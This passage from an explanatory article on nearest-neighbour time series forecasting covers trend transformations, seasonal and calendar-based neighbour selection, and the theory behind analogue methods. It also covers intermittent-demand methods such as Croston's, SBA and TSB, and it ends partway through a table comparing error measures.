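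Earlier studies had disagreed about which strategy was best. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the strategies using the same nearest-neighbour method on the 111 series of the NN5 forecasting competition, and multiple-output strategies performed best. This result may not hold for other methods or data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that the best strategy often depends on the model and advises choosing it as part of model selection. The R package tsfknn used multiple-output forecasting by default in 2019, but its current documentation on CRAN gives the recursive strategy as the default.

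### Series with a trend

The plain method can't follow a trend. With two lags, the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 gives three examples: (2, 4) led to 6, (4, 6) to 8 and (6, 8) to 10. The query is (8, 10), the nearest window is (6, 8), and with $k=1$ the forecast is 10. Recursive forecasts stay at 10 for every later period. Using more neighbours makes the forecast worse, because the extra ones come from earlier in the series. In the CRAN documentation, the series 1 to 8 with two neighbours gives a forecast of 7.5, which is below the last value.

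A forecast often needs to go outside the range of past values. Martínez and Frías (2026) report in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* that values in the test period went outside the historical range in about 76% of the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 competition.

The simplest remedy is differencing. The changes in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 are 2, 2, 2, 2, so the forecast change is 2 and the forecast is 12. However, if a series is a straight line plus independent noise, each change contains two noise terms, so differencing doubles the noise variance and makes the search for similar windows less reliable.

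An additive transformation avoids some of this by removing the level from each window. The program subtracts each window's mean from its values and target, finds neighbours among the transformed windows, and adds the query's mean to the averaged targets. The CRAN documentation uses the series 1, 3, 7, 9, 10, 12 as an example, with two lags and two neighbours.

| Window | Target | Window minus its mean | Target minus the mean |
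|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 7 | −1, 1 | 5 |
| 3, 7 | 9 | −2, 2 | 4 |
| 7, 9 | 10 | −1, 1 | 2 |
| 9, 10 | 12 | −0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 |

Subtracting its mean of 11 turns the query (10, 12) into (−1, 1). The windows (1, 3) and (7, 9) match it exactly after the same transformation. Their transformed targets are 5 and 2, which average 3.5, and adding back the query's mean gives a forecast of 14.5. Without the transformation, the nearest windows would be (9, 10) and (7, 9), and the forecast would be 11. In a rising series, the raw distance favours the most recent windows because their level is closest, whereas the transformed windows match by shape, whatever their level.

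This kind of transformation needs at least two lags. A single value minus its own mean is always zero, so every past window would be identical. The tsfknn package therefore now uses lags 1 to 5 when only one lag is significant.

If a series grows by a percentage, the forecaster can divide each window by its mean instead of subtracting the mean, then multiply the forecast by the query's mean. The next table shows each method applied, with two lags and one neighbour, to a straight line and to a series growing by 10% a period.

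| Method | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 100, 110, 121, 133.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kNN | 10 | 133.1 |
| Differencing | 12 | 145.2 |
| Additive transformation | 12 | 144.7 |
| Multiplicative transformation | 12.9 | 146.4 |
| Same growth continued | 12 | 146.4 |

Martínez and Frías compared the remedies on the M4 yearly series using regression trees. A regression tree sorts past windows into groups with a sequence of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average target of the group. Like kNN, trees handle trends poorly because they average past values. Each tree used five lags, and the forecast horizon was six years.

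| Treatment of trend | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Differencing, where a test called for it | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Additive transformation | 3.39 | 2.47 |
| Multiplicative transformation | 4.56 | 3.30 |
| Exponential smoothing, for comparison | 3.44 | 2.33 |

The additive transformation did best and brought the tree close to exponential smoothing. Subtracting the mean from the targets but not from the windows gave a mean error of 3.53, so most of the gain came from letting forecasts leave the historical range and only a little from matching windows by shape. Differencing did much better by median error than by mean error, which suggests that it forecast some series very badly. It is uncertain how far these results apply to kNN, but the additive transformation had already worked with kNN in earlier studies. The CRAN documentation also reports that, after much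 experimentation, the additive version was found to be generally better than the multiplicative one, and tsfknn now applies it by default.

A forecaster can also fit a trend line to the whole series, search for neighbours in the residuals, and add the extended line back. The forecast then depends on the trend continuing. The additive transformation has a milder form of this problem because, on a perfectly straight series, it extends the line indefinitely, as Holt's method does without damping.

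After subtracting the mean, the program can also divide each window and its target by the window's standard deviation, then reverse both steps on the forecast. A quiet stretch can then match a volatile one with the same shape. This is useful if the size of the swings doesn't help predict what comes next, but harmful if, for example, large swings tend to come before a fall.

### Using only windows from the same season

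Even with a full cycle of lags, a neighbour can come from the wrong part of the year. If a mild autumn looks like a cool spring, the search may pair them and forecast summer temperatures for the winter. Martínez, Frías and colleagues (2017), in *A specialized lazy learner for time series forecasting*, propose using what the forecaster knows about a series to exclude misleading neighbours. Martínez, Frías Bustamante and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with seasonality by narrowing the training set in time series forecasting*, apply this to seasons by building a separate kNN model for each one, so the January model contains only windows whose target is a January.

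Restricting the neighbours to examples whose target falls in the season being forecast ensures that the average includes only outcomes from that season, but it leaves few candidates. With twelve lags, eleven years of monthly data give 120 examples, of which only ten have a January target, so the square-root rule suggests three neighbours. With $k=10$, the forecast would be the plain average of all ten Januaries. The restriction should help most when windows are short or the seasonal pattern is noisy. With twelve lags and a strong pattern, as in the Nottingham series, the nearest windows tend to start in the right month anyway.

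Alternatively, the forecaster can keep all the examples by removing the seasonal pattern first, searching the adjusted series, and restoring the pattern at the end. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that this improved accuracy for every strategy they compared. This approach assumes that the adjusted values behave alike all year round, whereas separate seasonal models allow, for instance, cold spells to last longer in January than in July.

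### Neighbours chosen by calendar date

A forecaster can also ignore recent values when choosing neighbours and use every past observation from around the same calendar date. Murphy (2026) used this method in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* to answer questions from the ForecastBench benchmark that were drawn from DBnomics, a database of international economic statistics. For each question, the task was to estimate the probability that the average temperature at a French weather station would be higher on a given future date than on the day of the forecast.

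The neighbours are all the days within ten days of the target date in every earlier year, about 270 values from some 14 years of records. If $c$ of the $n$ neighbours are above the temperature on the day of the forecast, the estimated probability is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1. At Mont-de-Marsan, in south-west France, the average temperature on 26 October 2025 was 11.7 °C. To estimate the probability that 24 January 2026 would be warmer, the method uses all the days from 14 January to 3 February in earlier years as neighbours. If 40 of these 270 days had been warmer than 11.7 °C, the probability would be 41/272, or 15%. 24 January turned out colder than 26 October.

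Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always answering 50% scores 50 (B = 0.25). On 40 questions with 119 outcomes, the calendar method scored 59.1 (B = 0.167) and Cassi, an AI forecasting agent, scored 51.0 (B = 0.240). Murphy's system, an agent built on a language model, passed these questions to the calendar method without using the language model, which had done poorly with the raw temperature data.

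The 119 outcomes reflect the weather on only a handful of dates, because the questions started on just two days, 26 October and 9 November 2025, and resolved 7, 30 or 90 days later, and because temperatures at the stations are highly correlated (0.93 on average). Murphy also chose the method as the best of several, which may make its score look better than it should. The result does show that a simple count can produce useful forecasts when the seasonal pattern is this strong. Adding observations from nearby stations made almost no difference. Murphy expects further gains to come mainly from short-term weather forecasts, since the count ignores any warm or cold spell under way.

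For real economic series and share prices, Murphy describes a mixture that gives half the weight to a cautious estimate from a fitted trend line and half to a calendar count. The count compares the present level with past levels on days within a week of the target date in the past five years, so it fails on a trend just as plain kNN does. If a share stands at a five-year high, none of the roughly 52 earlier prices exceeds it, and the count gives a 1/54, or 2%, chance of a higher price. With the weights that Murphy uses for shares, the mixture gives between 23% and 28%, although Murphy considers 50% the best answer for a series so close to a random walk. Counting how often the price rose over the same number of days in earlier years would avoid the problem, for the same reason that differencing does. Murphy's full system, which gave the language model such estimates alongside the raw data,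 scored 49.6 on share prices and 53.2 on the economic series, about what a constant answer of 50% would have earned.

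## Why similar pasts can predict the future

Nearest-neighbour forecasting assumes that similar stretches of a series tend to continue in similar ways. Its accuracy depends on how much the next value varies after the same recent past and on how close a match the record contains. Statisticians studied the first factor while working on classification, and meteorologists encountered the second when they searched weather records.

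### Neighbours as a way to classify

In 1951 Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges, statisticians at Berkeley, wrote *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. They asked how to decide which of two populations an observation $z$ came from, given a sample from each. If the two probability densities, $f$ and $g$, are known, no rule does better than comparing the ratio $f(z)/g(z)$ with a threshold. The usual methods assumed normal distributions and estimated their parameters. Fix and Hodges wanted a rule that worked without such assumptions.

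Their rule pools the two samples, takes the $k$ values nearest to $z$ and counts how many come from each population. Suppose each sample has 100 values, and the nearest nine include six from the first population and three from the second. These are 6% and 3% of their respective samples. Both percentages cover the same small region around $z$, so its size cancels and their ratio, 2, estimates $f(z)/g(z)$.

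Fix and Hodges proved that the probability of this rule agreeing with the ideal one approaches 1 as the samples grow, provided that $k$ also grows but its share of the sample shrinks to zero. Increasing $k$ stabilizes the proportions, and the shrinking share keeps the neighbours close to $z$. The densities must be continuous at $z$ and not both zero there. The theorem concerned classification from independent observations, whereas successive values of a time series are not independent, and it gave no rate of convergence.

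In a second report, also titled *Discriminatory Analysis*, Fix and Hodges (1952) calculated the errors for small samples and for a single neighbour. They thought the single-neighbour rule, the simplest, probably matched what people already did, as when a doctor remembers an earlier patient with similar symptoms. For two normal populations whose means are two standard deviations apart, the ideal rule misclassifies 15.9% of observations, while the single-neighbour rule misclassifies 22.5%, even with unlimited samples.

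In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that this loss has a general limit. According to the pattern-recognition website 37steps, they found that a single neighbour from a very large random sample gives an error less than twice the lowest possible one. Suppose 90% of the observations at some point belong to the first class. The ideal rule always picks that class and errs 10% of the time. With a very large sample, the nearest neighbour lies almost at the same point, so it also belongs to the first class with probability 0.9. The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the neighbour and the new observation belong to different classes, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

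The same argument works for forecasts of a number. If the best possible forecast has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ perfectly matched neighbours has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

because the neighbours' own outcomes contain noise too. One neighbour doubles the variance, while ten raise it by only 10%. All of this assumes perfect matches, which a real record may not contain.

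### Lorenz's search for similar weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz looked for such matches in the atmosphere and called them analogues. His 1969 study used five years of twice-daily measurements at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. Each measurement gave the heights at which air pressure fell to 850, 500 and 200 hectopascals. Lorenz compared states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, to avoid matching summer with winter.

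Lorenz wanted to measure how predictable the weather is. If two states are nearly alike, one can be treated as the other plus a small error, and how fast they diverge shows how quickly a forecast would go wrong. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". The differences between the closest pairs doubled in about eight days on average. By extrapolation, he estimated that very small differences would double in about 2.5 days.

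The extrapolation is based on the assumption that the difference between two states grows more slowly as it nears the difference between unrelated states. If so, the increase in doubling time from 2.5 days to eight implies that even the closest pairs differed by roughly 70% as much as unrelated states.

Lorenz later supervised a thesis, *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, that repeated the exercise in a laboratory by comparing a hundred photographs of a moving fluid surface. Again the matches were only mediocre, and rotating the photographs to create more pairs produced no better ones. The smallest differences doubled in 6.6 of the experiment's "days", and the extrapolated doubling time was 1.7 "days".

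Huug van den Dool explained the shortage of good matches in 1994 by calculating that a record would have to span about $10^{30}$ years to contain two weather patterns that agree within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites this figure to explain why forecasts from past El Niño events often disappoint. The six past cases it uses for one forecast developed very differently from each other.

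### The effect of dimension

*The prediction of future from the past* (2012) derives the average wait for a similar state to recur from a result by the mathematician Mark Kac. If a system spends one day in a thousand in a set of similar states, it returns to them every thousand days on average. The chance of being within a small distance $r$ of a given state shrinks in proportion to $r^d$, where $d$ is the dimension, roughly the number of quantities that vary independently. Finding a past state half as far away therefore requires a record $2^d$ times as long.

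Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, turned this into a formula for the typical distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in a record of $L$ states:

$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{L}\right)^{1/d}$$

The table applies it to the single nearest neighbour and gives distances as a share of the overall spread of the states. The 120 windows come from the monthly example in the previous section.

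| Dimension | Distance, 120 windows | Distance, 12,000 windows | Windows needed for a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The formula also implies that the tenth neighbour is about 3.2 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only about 1.2 times as far in twelve. In twelve dimensions, all the neighbours are about equally poor matches, so giving the closer ones more weight makes little difference.

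The dimension can be much smaller than the number of values in a window. For example, windows of twelve monthly temperatures differ mostly because they start in different months, so two windows with the same starting month are similar. Chance variation in each month adds dimensions, but these matter only when the forecaster wants matches closer than the size of that variation.

Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, is a separate obstacle. If differences double every 2.5 days, a match twice as close extends a useful forecast by about 2.5 days, but in five dimensions, finding that match requires a record 32 times as long. *The prediction of future from the past* therefore argues that dimension limits a forecaster with data but no equations more than chaos does. It gives tide forecasting as a successful example. Water levels are chaotic in detail, but the large, slow movements that matter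 to ships have a low dimension, and people in the early nineteenth century compiled useful tide tables from past records. Those who later improved the tables fitted a limited number of periodic waves to the records instead of searching for analogues, so the example supports forecasting from the past more than it supports nearest-neighbour methods.

Meteorologists responded to van den Dool's result by reducing the dimension before searching, for instance by matching a smaller region or a few summary variables. Platzer and colleagues report that with this approach and longer records, meteorologists can now find good analogues in many situations and usually average a few tens of them.

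### Delay windows and chaotic series

Lorenz had measurements from a thousand places, but many forecasters have only one series, even when several quantities determine its future. When a tide gauge reads two metres, the tide may be rising or falling, and it takes the next reading to tell which. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved more generally that, in a deterministic system without measurement error, a window of more than $2d$ successive values is normally enough to tell all the states apart. Windows that are close together then come from states that are close together, so matching windows can work even if the forecaster doesn't know what drives the series.

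Doyne Farmer and John Sidorowich used such delay windows to forecast chaotic series in 1987. They found the past windows nearest to the present one, fitted a simple local relationship between those windows and the values that followed, and applied it to the present window. They tested the method on simulated series and on measurements from laboratory fluids. They aimed for short-term prediction because chaos rules out long-term prediction.

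A small example shows the limit. In a series where each value $x$ is followed by $4x(1-x)$, each value determines all later ones. Suppose the present value is 0.20 and the best past match is 0.21.

| Steps ahead | Actual value | Value after the match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.664 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.382 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.209 | 0.376 |

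One step ahead the forecast is good, but after five steps it is useless.

George Sugihara and Robert May used this decay as a diagnostic in 1990. They forecast each series from the smallest set of past windows that surrounded the present one, giving closer windows more weight, and measured the correlation between forecasts and outcomes at each horizon. The correlation should fall as the horizon lengthens in a chaotic series, but stay about the same in a regular cycle with measurement error, because the error does not grow. It fell for measles cases, which suggested chaos, but not for chickenpox, which suggested a seasonal cycle with added noise. A falling correlation does not establish chaos, because autocorrelated noise also becomes harder to forecast further ahead. Sugihara and May used differenced series to reduce this problem.

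Delay windows have also helped to forecast tropical cyclones. Klaus Fraedrich (2007), in *Forecasting: Predictability, Probability, and Persistence*, describes a method for the Australian region that matches the last day of a storm's track, recorded every six hours, with past tracks. Each window holds twelve numbers, four each for the change in latitude, the change in longitude and the cosine of the latitude. Adding more variables made the forecasts worse. In separate trials, combining a numerical weather model with a statistical forecast based partly on analogues cut one- and two-day position errors by 15–20% compared with the best single method. Fraedrich considers records too short to use the method for everyday weather.

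Even a perfect match can mislead if the forecaster cannot observe everything that affects the outcome. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, separated this source of error from imperfect matching. They simulated a simplified, chaotic three-variable model of convection, with random disturbances representing unobserved small-scale motion, and compared three sets of 50 forecasts. The first set started from the 50 nearest past states and followed what had happened next. The second started from the true state but had new random disturbances. The third started from the past states but had the true disturbances.

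At the start, the spread of the analogue forecasts came entirely from imperfect matches, so it was too wide. It soon grew in much the same way as the spread caused by the unobserved disturbances. A longer record would bring the starting points closer together, but it would not remove the disturbances. Imperfect matches contributed more to the spread in states the system rarely visited, because matches there were poor, and the small disturbances contributed more elsewhere.

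### Yakowitz's convergence theorem

Most business and economic series are noisy, and nobody expects them to follow exact laws. Sidney Yakowitz of the University of Arizona gave the method a statistical basis for such series in 1987. His theorem concerns a stationary series in which the next value depends on the last $d$ values plus chance, and in which the influence of the distant past fades quickly. If the expected next value also changes smoothly with the window, the nearest-neighbour forecast approaches the best possible forecast as the record grows. With a suitable $k$, the mean squared gap between the two shrinks in proportion to

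$$n^{-4/(d+4)}$$

where $n$ is the number of past windows.

The rate comes from balancing two errors. Averaging $k$ outcomes leaves noise with a variance proportional to $1/k$. The neighbours also lie at a distance of about $(k/n)^{1/d}$ from the present window. If they surround it evenly, overestimates on one side cancel underestimates on the other, leaving an error proportional to the square of the distance, so the squared error is proportional to $(k/n)^{4/d}$. A larger $k$ reduces the first error and increases the second, and the total is smallest when $k$ grows in proportion to $n^{4/(d+4)}$.

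To halve the mean squared gap, a forecaster needs 2.4 times as much data with one lag, four times as much with four lags, and sixteen times as much with twelve. A model with a fixed number of parameters needs only twice as much if it has the right form. Shorter windows converge faster, but to a worse forecast if they leave out a lag that matters.

With four lags, the best $k$ grows as the square root of $n$, which matches the rule of thumb from the previous section. With twelve lags, it grows only as the fourth root, which would give about 3 for 120 windows instead of 11. But the theorem gives only the growth rate, so the best $k$ for a particular series could be several times larger or smaller.

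### Rainfall and rivers

Hydrologists were among the first to try nearest-neighbour forecasting on real data. In 1987 Magnus Karlsson and Yakowitz proposed it as an alternative to linear models for forecasting runoff, the water that reaches a river after rain. The method is promising here because a river's response to rain is not linear. Twenty millimetres may barely raise the river after a dry month and cause a flood after a wet one. A linear model adds the same amount of flow for each millimetre, whereas a search over recent rainfall and flow compares wet periods with wet periods, without anyone having to specify how soil moisture works.

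In 1990 Galeati forecast daily river discharge with nearest neighbours and with an ARX model, a linear regression on past flows and rainfall. The nearest-neighbour method used windows of recent rainfall and flow, and its forecasts compared favourably with the linear model's. Record floods remain a problem for this method, because an average of past flows stays within the range already observed.

### Neighbour distances in dependent data

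The distance formula above assumes that past states are independent, but neighbouring windows in a time series overlap and resemble each other. A thousand such windows may therefore contain much less variety than a thousand independent ones. In *Nearest-Neighbor Radii under Dependent Sampling*, Gao, Hou and Lin (2026) asked whether this changes how fast the distances shrink.

When the dependence between observations falls off exponentially with the time between them, the average distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is proportional to $(k/n)^{1/s}$, as it is for independent observations. Here $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is the local dimension of the data around the point of interest, which can be smaller than the number of lags. Dependence affects only the constant of proportionality and how much the distance varies from sample to sample. The proof of the upper bound requires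 $k$ to be at least a constant multiple of $\log n$. Many stationary ARMA processes, which are ARIMA models without differencing, meet the condition on dependence. The theorem does not cover series with a trend, because it requires every observation to have the same distribution.

Two simulation results qualify the theorem. Distances shrank at the predicted rate when dependence was weak, but not when it was strong. In the strongly dependent one-dimensional cases, 6,400 observations were equivalent to at most 90 independent ones, so the sample was too small for the theory to apply. In another simulation, the data had 20 coordinates but came from a process with only three or five dimensions. The estimated exponents were about 2.8 and 4.8, much closer to the true dimensions than to 20.

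The theorem also concerns the distance to a point fixed in advance, but a forecaster searches for neighbours of the latest window, which belongs to the same series as the past ones. Gao and colleagues note that the bound does not automatically apply to a point chosen from the sample. A short distance does not guarantee a good forecast either, because similar windows can have different continuations.

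Gao and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours on real series against MOMENT, a neural network trained beforehand on a large collection of time series. They tuned the distance measure, the weighting and $k$, which could range from 1 to 31. On a standard set of long-horizon benchmarks, the average squared error was 0.628 for nearest neighbours and 0.617 for MOMENT, a difference of less than 2%. Compressing the windows to fewer dimensions before the search lowered the nearest-neighbour error only to 0.627.

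Short-horizon forecasts were less accurate when the neighbours came from a different group of series than the target. Nearest neighbours had an sMAPE of 27.2%, compared with 14.5% for MOMENT. When the neighbours came from the same group as the target, their sMAPE was 16.2%, so much of the extra error probably came from searching series that behaved differently. Gao and colleagues took MOMENT's figures from its paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences between the two methods, such as the one at long horizons, may partly reflect differences in testing.

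## Series with many zeros

A spare-parts warehouse may hold thousands of items that sell only once or twice a year. Forecasters call such demand intermittent. Sales are zero in many periods and can vary widely in size in the others. Such items can make up as much as 60% of the value of an organisation's stock, according to Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014) in *Intermittent demand forecasting*. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* says such series are becoming more common because companies sell more variants of each product and record sales by the day or hour.

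### Why the forecast is highest after a sale

Suppose a part sells 10 units every tenth month, an average of 1 a month. Simple smoothing with $\alpha = 0.2$ settles into a cycle. Each sale raises the level to 2.24, which then shrinks by a fifth every month to 0.30 just before the next sale. The forecasts correctly average 1, but they are highest when the next sale is furthest away.

Exponential smoothing gives its highest forecast just after a sale, which is when a storekeeper usually reorders because the stock has fallen. In 1972 J. D. Croston calculated that, for sales of a constant quantity at fixed intervals, the resulting stock could be up to double what was needed.

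The excess is larger when sales come at random. If the part has a 10% chance of selling 10 units in any month, the level before a sale averages 1, and the sale raises it to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. In general, if a sale occurs every $p$ periods on average, the forecast just after a sale is too high by a fraction $\alpha(p-1)$ of average demand, or 180% in this example, as Syntetos (2001) explains in *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the excess but makes the forecast respond more slowly.

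How the forecast should change between sales depends on who is buying. It should rise with each month without a sale if a few customers restock when they run out, and stay flat if many customers buy independently. Simple exponential smoothing lowers it in both cases.

### Croston's method

Croston proposed smoothing two quantities separately, the size of a sale and the gap between sales. The gap counts the periods from one sale to the next, so sales in consecutive months have a gap of 1. When a sale of $y_t$ units arrives $d_t$ periods after the previous one, the forecaster updates the average size $z$ and the average gap $g$ and divides one by the other:

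$$z_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)z_{t-1}, \qquad g_t = \alpha d_t + (1-\alpha)g_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \frac{z_t}{g_t}$$

The estimates do not change in periods without a sale. If there is a sale in every period, the gap between sales is always 1 and the method is the same as simple exponential smoothing.

Suppose a part's sales have averaged 6 units each and 3 months apart, so the forecast is 2 units a month. The last sale was in the month before the table starts, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

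| Month | Sales | Simple smoothing | Croston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.26 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

In month 5 the average size rises from 6 to 6.4 and the average gap from 3 to 3.4, so Croston's forecast falls to 6.4/3.4 = 1.88. The sale was larger but also came later than usual. Simple smoothing nearly triples its forecast in the same month.

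The forecast of 1.88 units a month is an average rate. It does not predict when the next sale will come, and the part will almost never sell about two units in any one month.

Croston assumed that each period has the same chance of a sale, that the sizes of sales and the gaps between them are independent, and that their averages never change. In that case, a plain average of the whole history would be more precise than smoothing. Babai and colleagues still defend smoothing because, with so few sales, a forecaster would need something like ten years of data to detect a drifting average, and smoothing gives some protection against undetected drift.

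Croston's method is only useful if zeros are frequent enough. In simulations by Johnston and Boylan, a method with the same forecasts as Croston's had lower squared errors than simple smoothing once the average gap between nonzero values exceeded about 1.25 periods.

### The bias and its correction

Croston's method was disappointing in early tests on real data. Willemain and others found in 1994 that it was clearly better than simple smoothing on simulated series but only slightly better on industrial ones. In 1997 Sani and Kingsman compared the costs and service levels of several methods for slow-moving stock and found that a one-year moving average did better overall than Croston's method.

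Syntetos found that Croston had mistakenly treated the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. Suppose every sale is 6 units and the gap between sales is equally likely to be one month or five. The average gap is three months, so demand averages 2 units a month. With $\alpha = 1$, the forecast uses only the latest gap and is either 6/1 = 6 or 6/5 = 1.2. These average 3.6, which is too high because short gaps raise the forecast more than long gaps lower it.

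A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bias because the smoothed gap varies less. As a fraction of average demand, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, Croston's forecasts are about 7% too high when the average gap between demands is 3 periods, and 10% too high when it is 10 periods. In simulations with $\alpha$ up to 0.2, Syntetos found that the formula for this bias was accurate to within about 0.2% of average demand.

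Syntetos and Boylan's correction multiplies Croston's forecast by $1-\alpha/2$, or 0.9 in this example. Forecasters call the result the Syntetos-Boylan approximation, or SBA. It leaves the forecast about 3% too low with an average gap of 3 and 1% too low with a gap of 10. But for an item that sells every month, Croston's method has no bias, and the correction makes the forecast 10% too low. Another version by Syntetos avoids this by also subtracting $\alpha/2$ from the gap:

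$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \frac{(1-\alpha/2)\,z_t}{g_t-\alpha/2}$$

This is unbiased for both fast and slow sellers, but its forecasts fluctuate more than SBA's. On 18,750 items from Britain's Royal Air Force, Eaves and Kingsman found SBA more accurate than Croston's original method.

### Items that stop selling

Neither correction helps when an item stops selling altogether. Croston's method changes the forecast only when there is a sale, so an obsolete part with a forecast of 2 a month keeps that forecast indefinitely. Some users have added their own rules, such as forecasting zero after two years without a sale.

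Obsolete stock is a common problem. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, cite a large petrochemical company where 54% of the stocked parts had seen no demand for five years. They also cite a report that 18% of the US Department of Defense's spare parts, worth $1.5 billion, had no demand.

Their method, known as TSB after their initials, replaces the gap with the probability $\pi$ of a sale in any one period. The forecaster can update a probability every period, because a month without a sale is evidence too:

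$$\pi_t = \delta x_t + (1-\delta)\pi_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \pi_t z_t$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if there was a sale and 0 if not, and $\delta$ is a second smoothing parameter. The average size $z$ still changes only after a sale. With $\delta = 0.05$, a forecast of 2 a month falls to 1.08 after a year without sales, 0.58 after two years and 0.09 after five.

TSB is unbiased over all periods, but just after a sale it forecasts too high, as simple smoothing does, because the sale has just raised $\pi$. The excess is a fraction $\delta(p-1)$ of average demand, or 45% for an average gap of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$. Babai and colleagues point out that TSB updates the probability about $p$ times as often as Croston's method updates the gap, so dividing Croston's parameter by $p$ gives about the same speed of adjustment. For $\alpha = 0.2$ and a gap of 10, this gives $\delta = 0.02$, which reduces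 the excess after a sale to 18% but slows the response to obsolescence, so that two years after the last sale the forecast is still 62% of its old value.

Items that are really declining are hard to identify. To find them, Babai and colleagues divided each item's history into blocks and selected the items whose average fell from every block to the next. They found 469 among 3,000 car parts, using three blocks, and 190 among 5,000 RAF parts, using four. In series with no trend, three averages would be in falling order one time in six and four averages one time in 24, which would give about 500 and 208 items. Most of the selected items may therefore have declined only by chance.

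### Matching runs of sales

Croston's method and its variants assume that sales follow no pattern beyond their average size and frequency. Nikolopoulos, Babai and Bozos argue in *Forecasting supply chain sporadic demand with nearest neighbor approaches* (2016) that this assumption often makes no sense to practitioners, who know that they repeat the same ordering and restocking tactics at irregular intervals. A nearest-neighbour search can pick up such repetitions even when there is no seasonal cycle.

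Their method takes the latest unbroken run of non-zero values as the query and compares it with every earlier stretch of the same length in the same series, including stretches that contain zeros. If the latest value is zero, there is no run to match, so the method uses the naive forecast, which is also zero.

Their example is a series of thirteen weekly values: 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3. The last two values are 2 and 3. Weeks 2 and 3 match them exactly and were followed by 1, so the forecast with one neighbour is 1. The next closest pair is 2, 2 in weeks 6 and 7, which was followed by 0, so the forecast with two neighbours is 0.5. The actual value in week 14 was 1. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence for it, because the plain average of the thirteen weeks, 1.15, would have been nearly as accurate.

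Nikolopoulos and colleagues first tested the method on 480 simulated series with built-in repeating patterns. They varied the share of zeros, the noise, and how often the pattern recurred, then forecast the second half of each series one step at a time. All five neighbour versions had a lower mean squared error than simple smoothing, Croston's method, SBA and TSB. The best version used three neighbours with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and its error was 18% lower than that of TSB, the best of those four.

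The neighbour methods' advantage depended on how clear the patterns were. They were always more accurate when a series contained only one pattern, but less accurate when three different patterns came between each pattern and its repetition and 80% of the values were zero. In the latter case, with low noise, forecasting from a single neighbour gave twice the squared error of SBA because it often copied the wrong pattern.

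The next test used 24 months of demand for 3,000 car parts, with the last 11 months held back. Nikolopoulos and colleagues also ranked the parts by the autocorrelation of their runs of sales and tested the top quarter separately. The table shows mean squared errors, using the best smoothing parameter for each smoothing method.

| Method | All 3,000 parts | 750 most patterned parts |
|---|---|---|
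| One neighbour | 129.1 | 5.37 |
| Four neighbours, equal weights | 84.6 | 3.29 |
| Simple smoothing | 75.0 | 3.28 |
| Croston | 75.2 | 3.24 |
| SBA | 74.9 | 3.25 |
| TSB | 75.0 | 3.28 |

Over all the parts, the best nearest-neighbour version had an error 13% higher than SBA's. On the most patterned parts, its error was 1.5% higher than that of Croston's method. Nikolopoulos and colleagues report that it beat simple smoothing on those parts by 1.8%, but they used $\alpha = 0.05$, which was best for the full set. With $\alpha = 0.15$, simple smoothing was slightly more accurate.

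Two features of the data limit what we can conclude from the test. The median part sold in about four months out of five, so its latest run of sales would often be several months long, and a history of 13 to 23 months contains few comparable runs. That sales frequency is also close to the point where Croston's method stops being better than simple smoothing, which may be why the smoothing methods hardly differ. The largest sellers also dominate the averages. The 750 patterned parts make up a quarter of the set but contribute only about 1% of its total squared error.

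Nikolopoulos and colleagues recommend SBA or TSB as the default, and nearest-neighbour methods only for items known to have a pattern that will recur. Their results support the default, but the evidence for using nearest neighbours on those items comes mainly from the simulation.

### How the error measure decides the winner

Nikolopoulos and colleagues ranked methods by squared error, but absolute error can give a very different ranking. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, give the example of an item that sells nothing in nine months out of ten and 10 units in the other.

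| Forecast for every month | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1, the true average | 1.8 | 9 |

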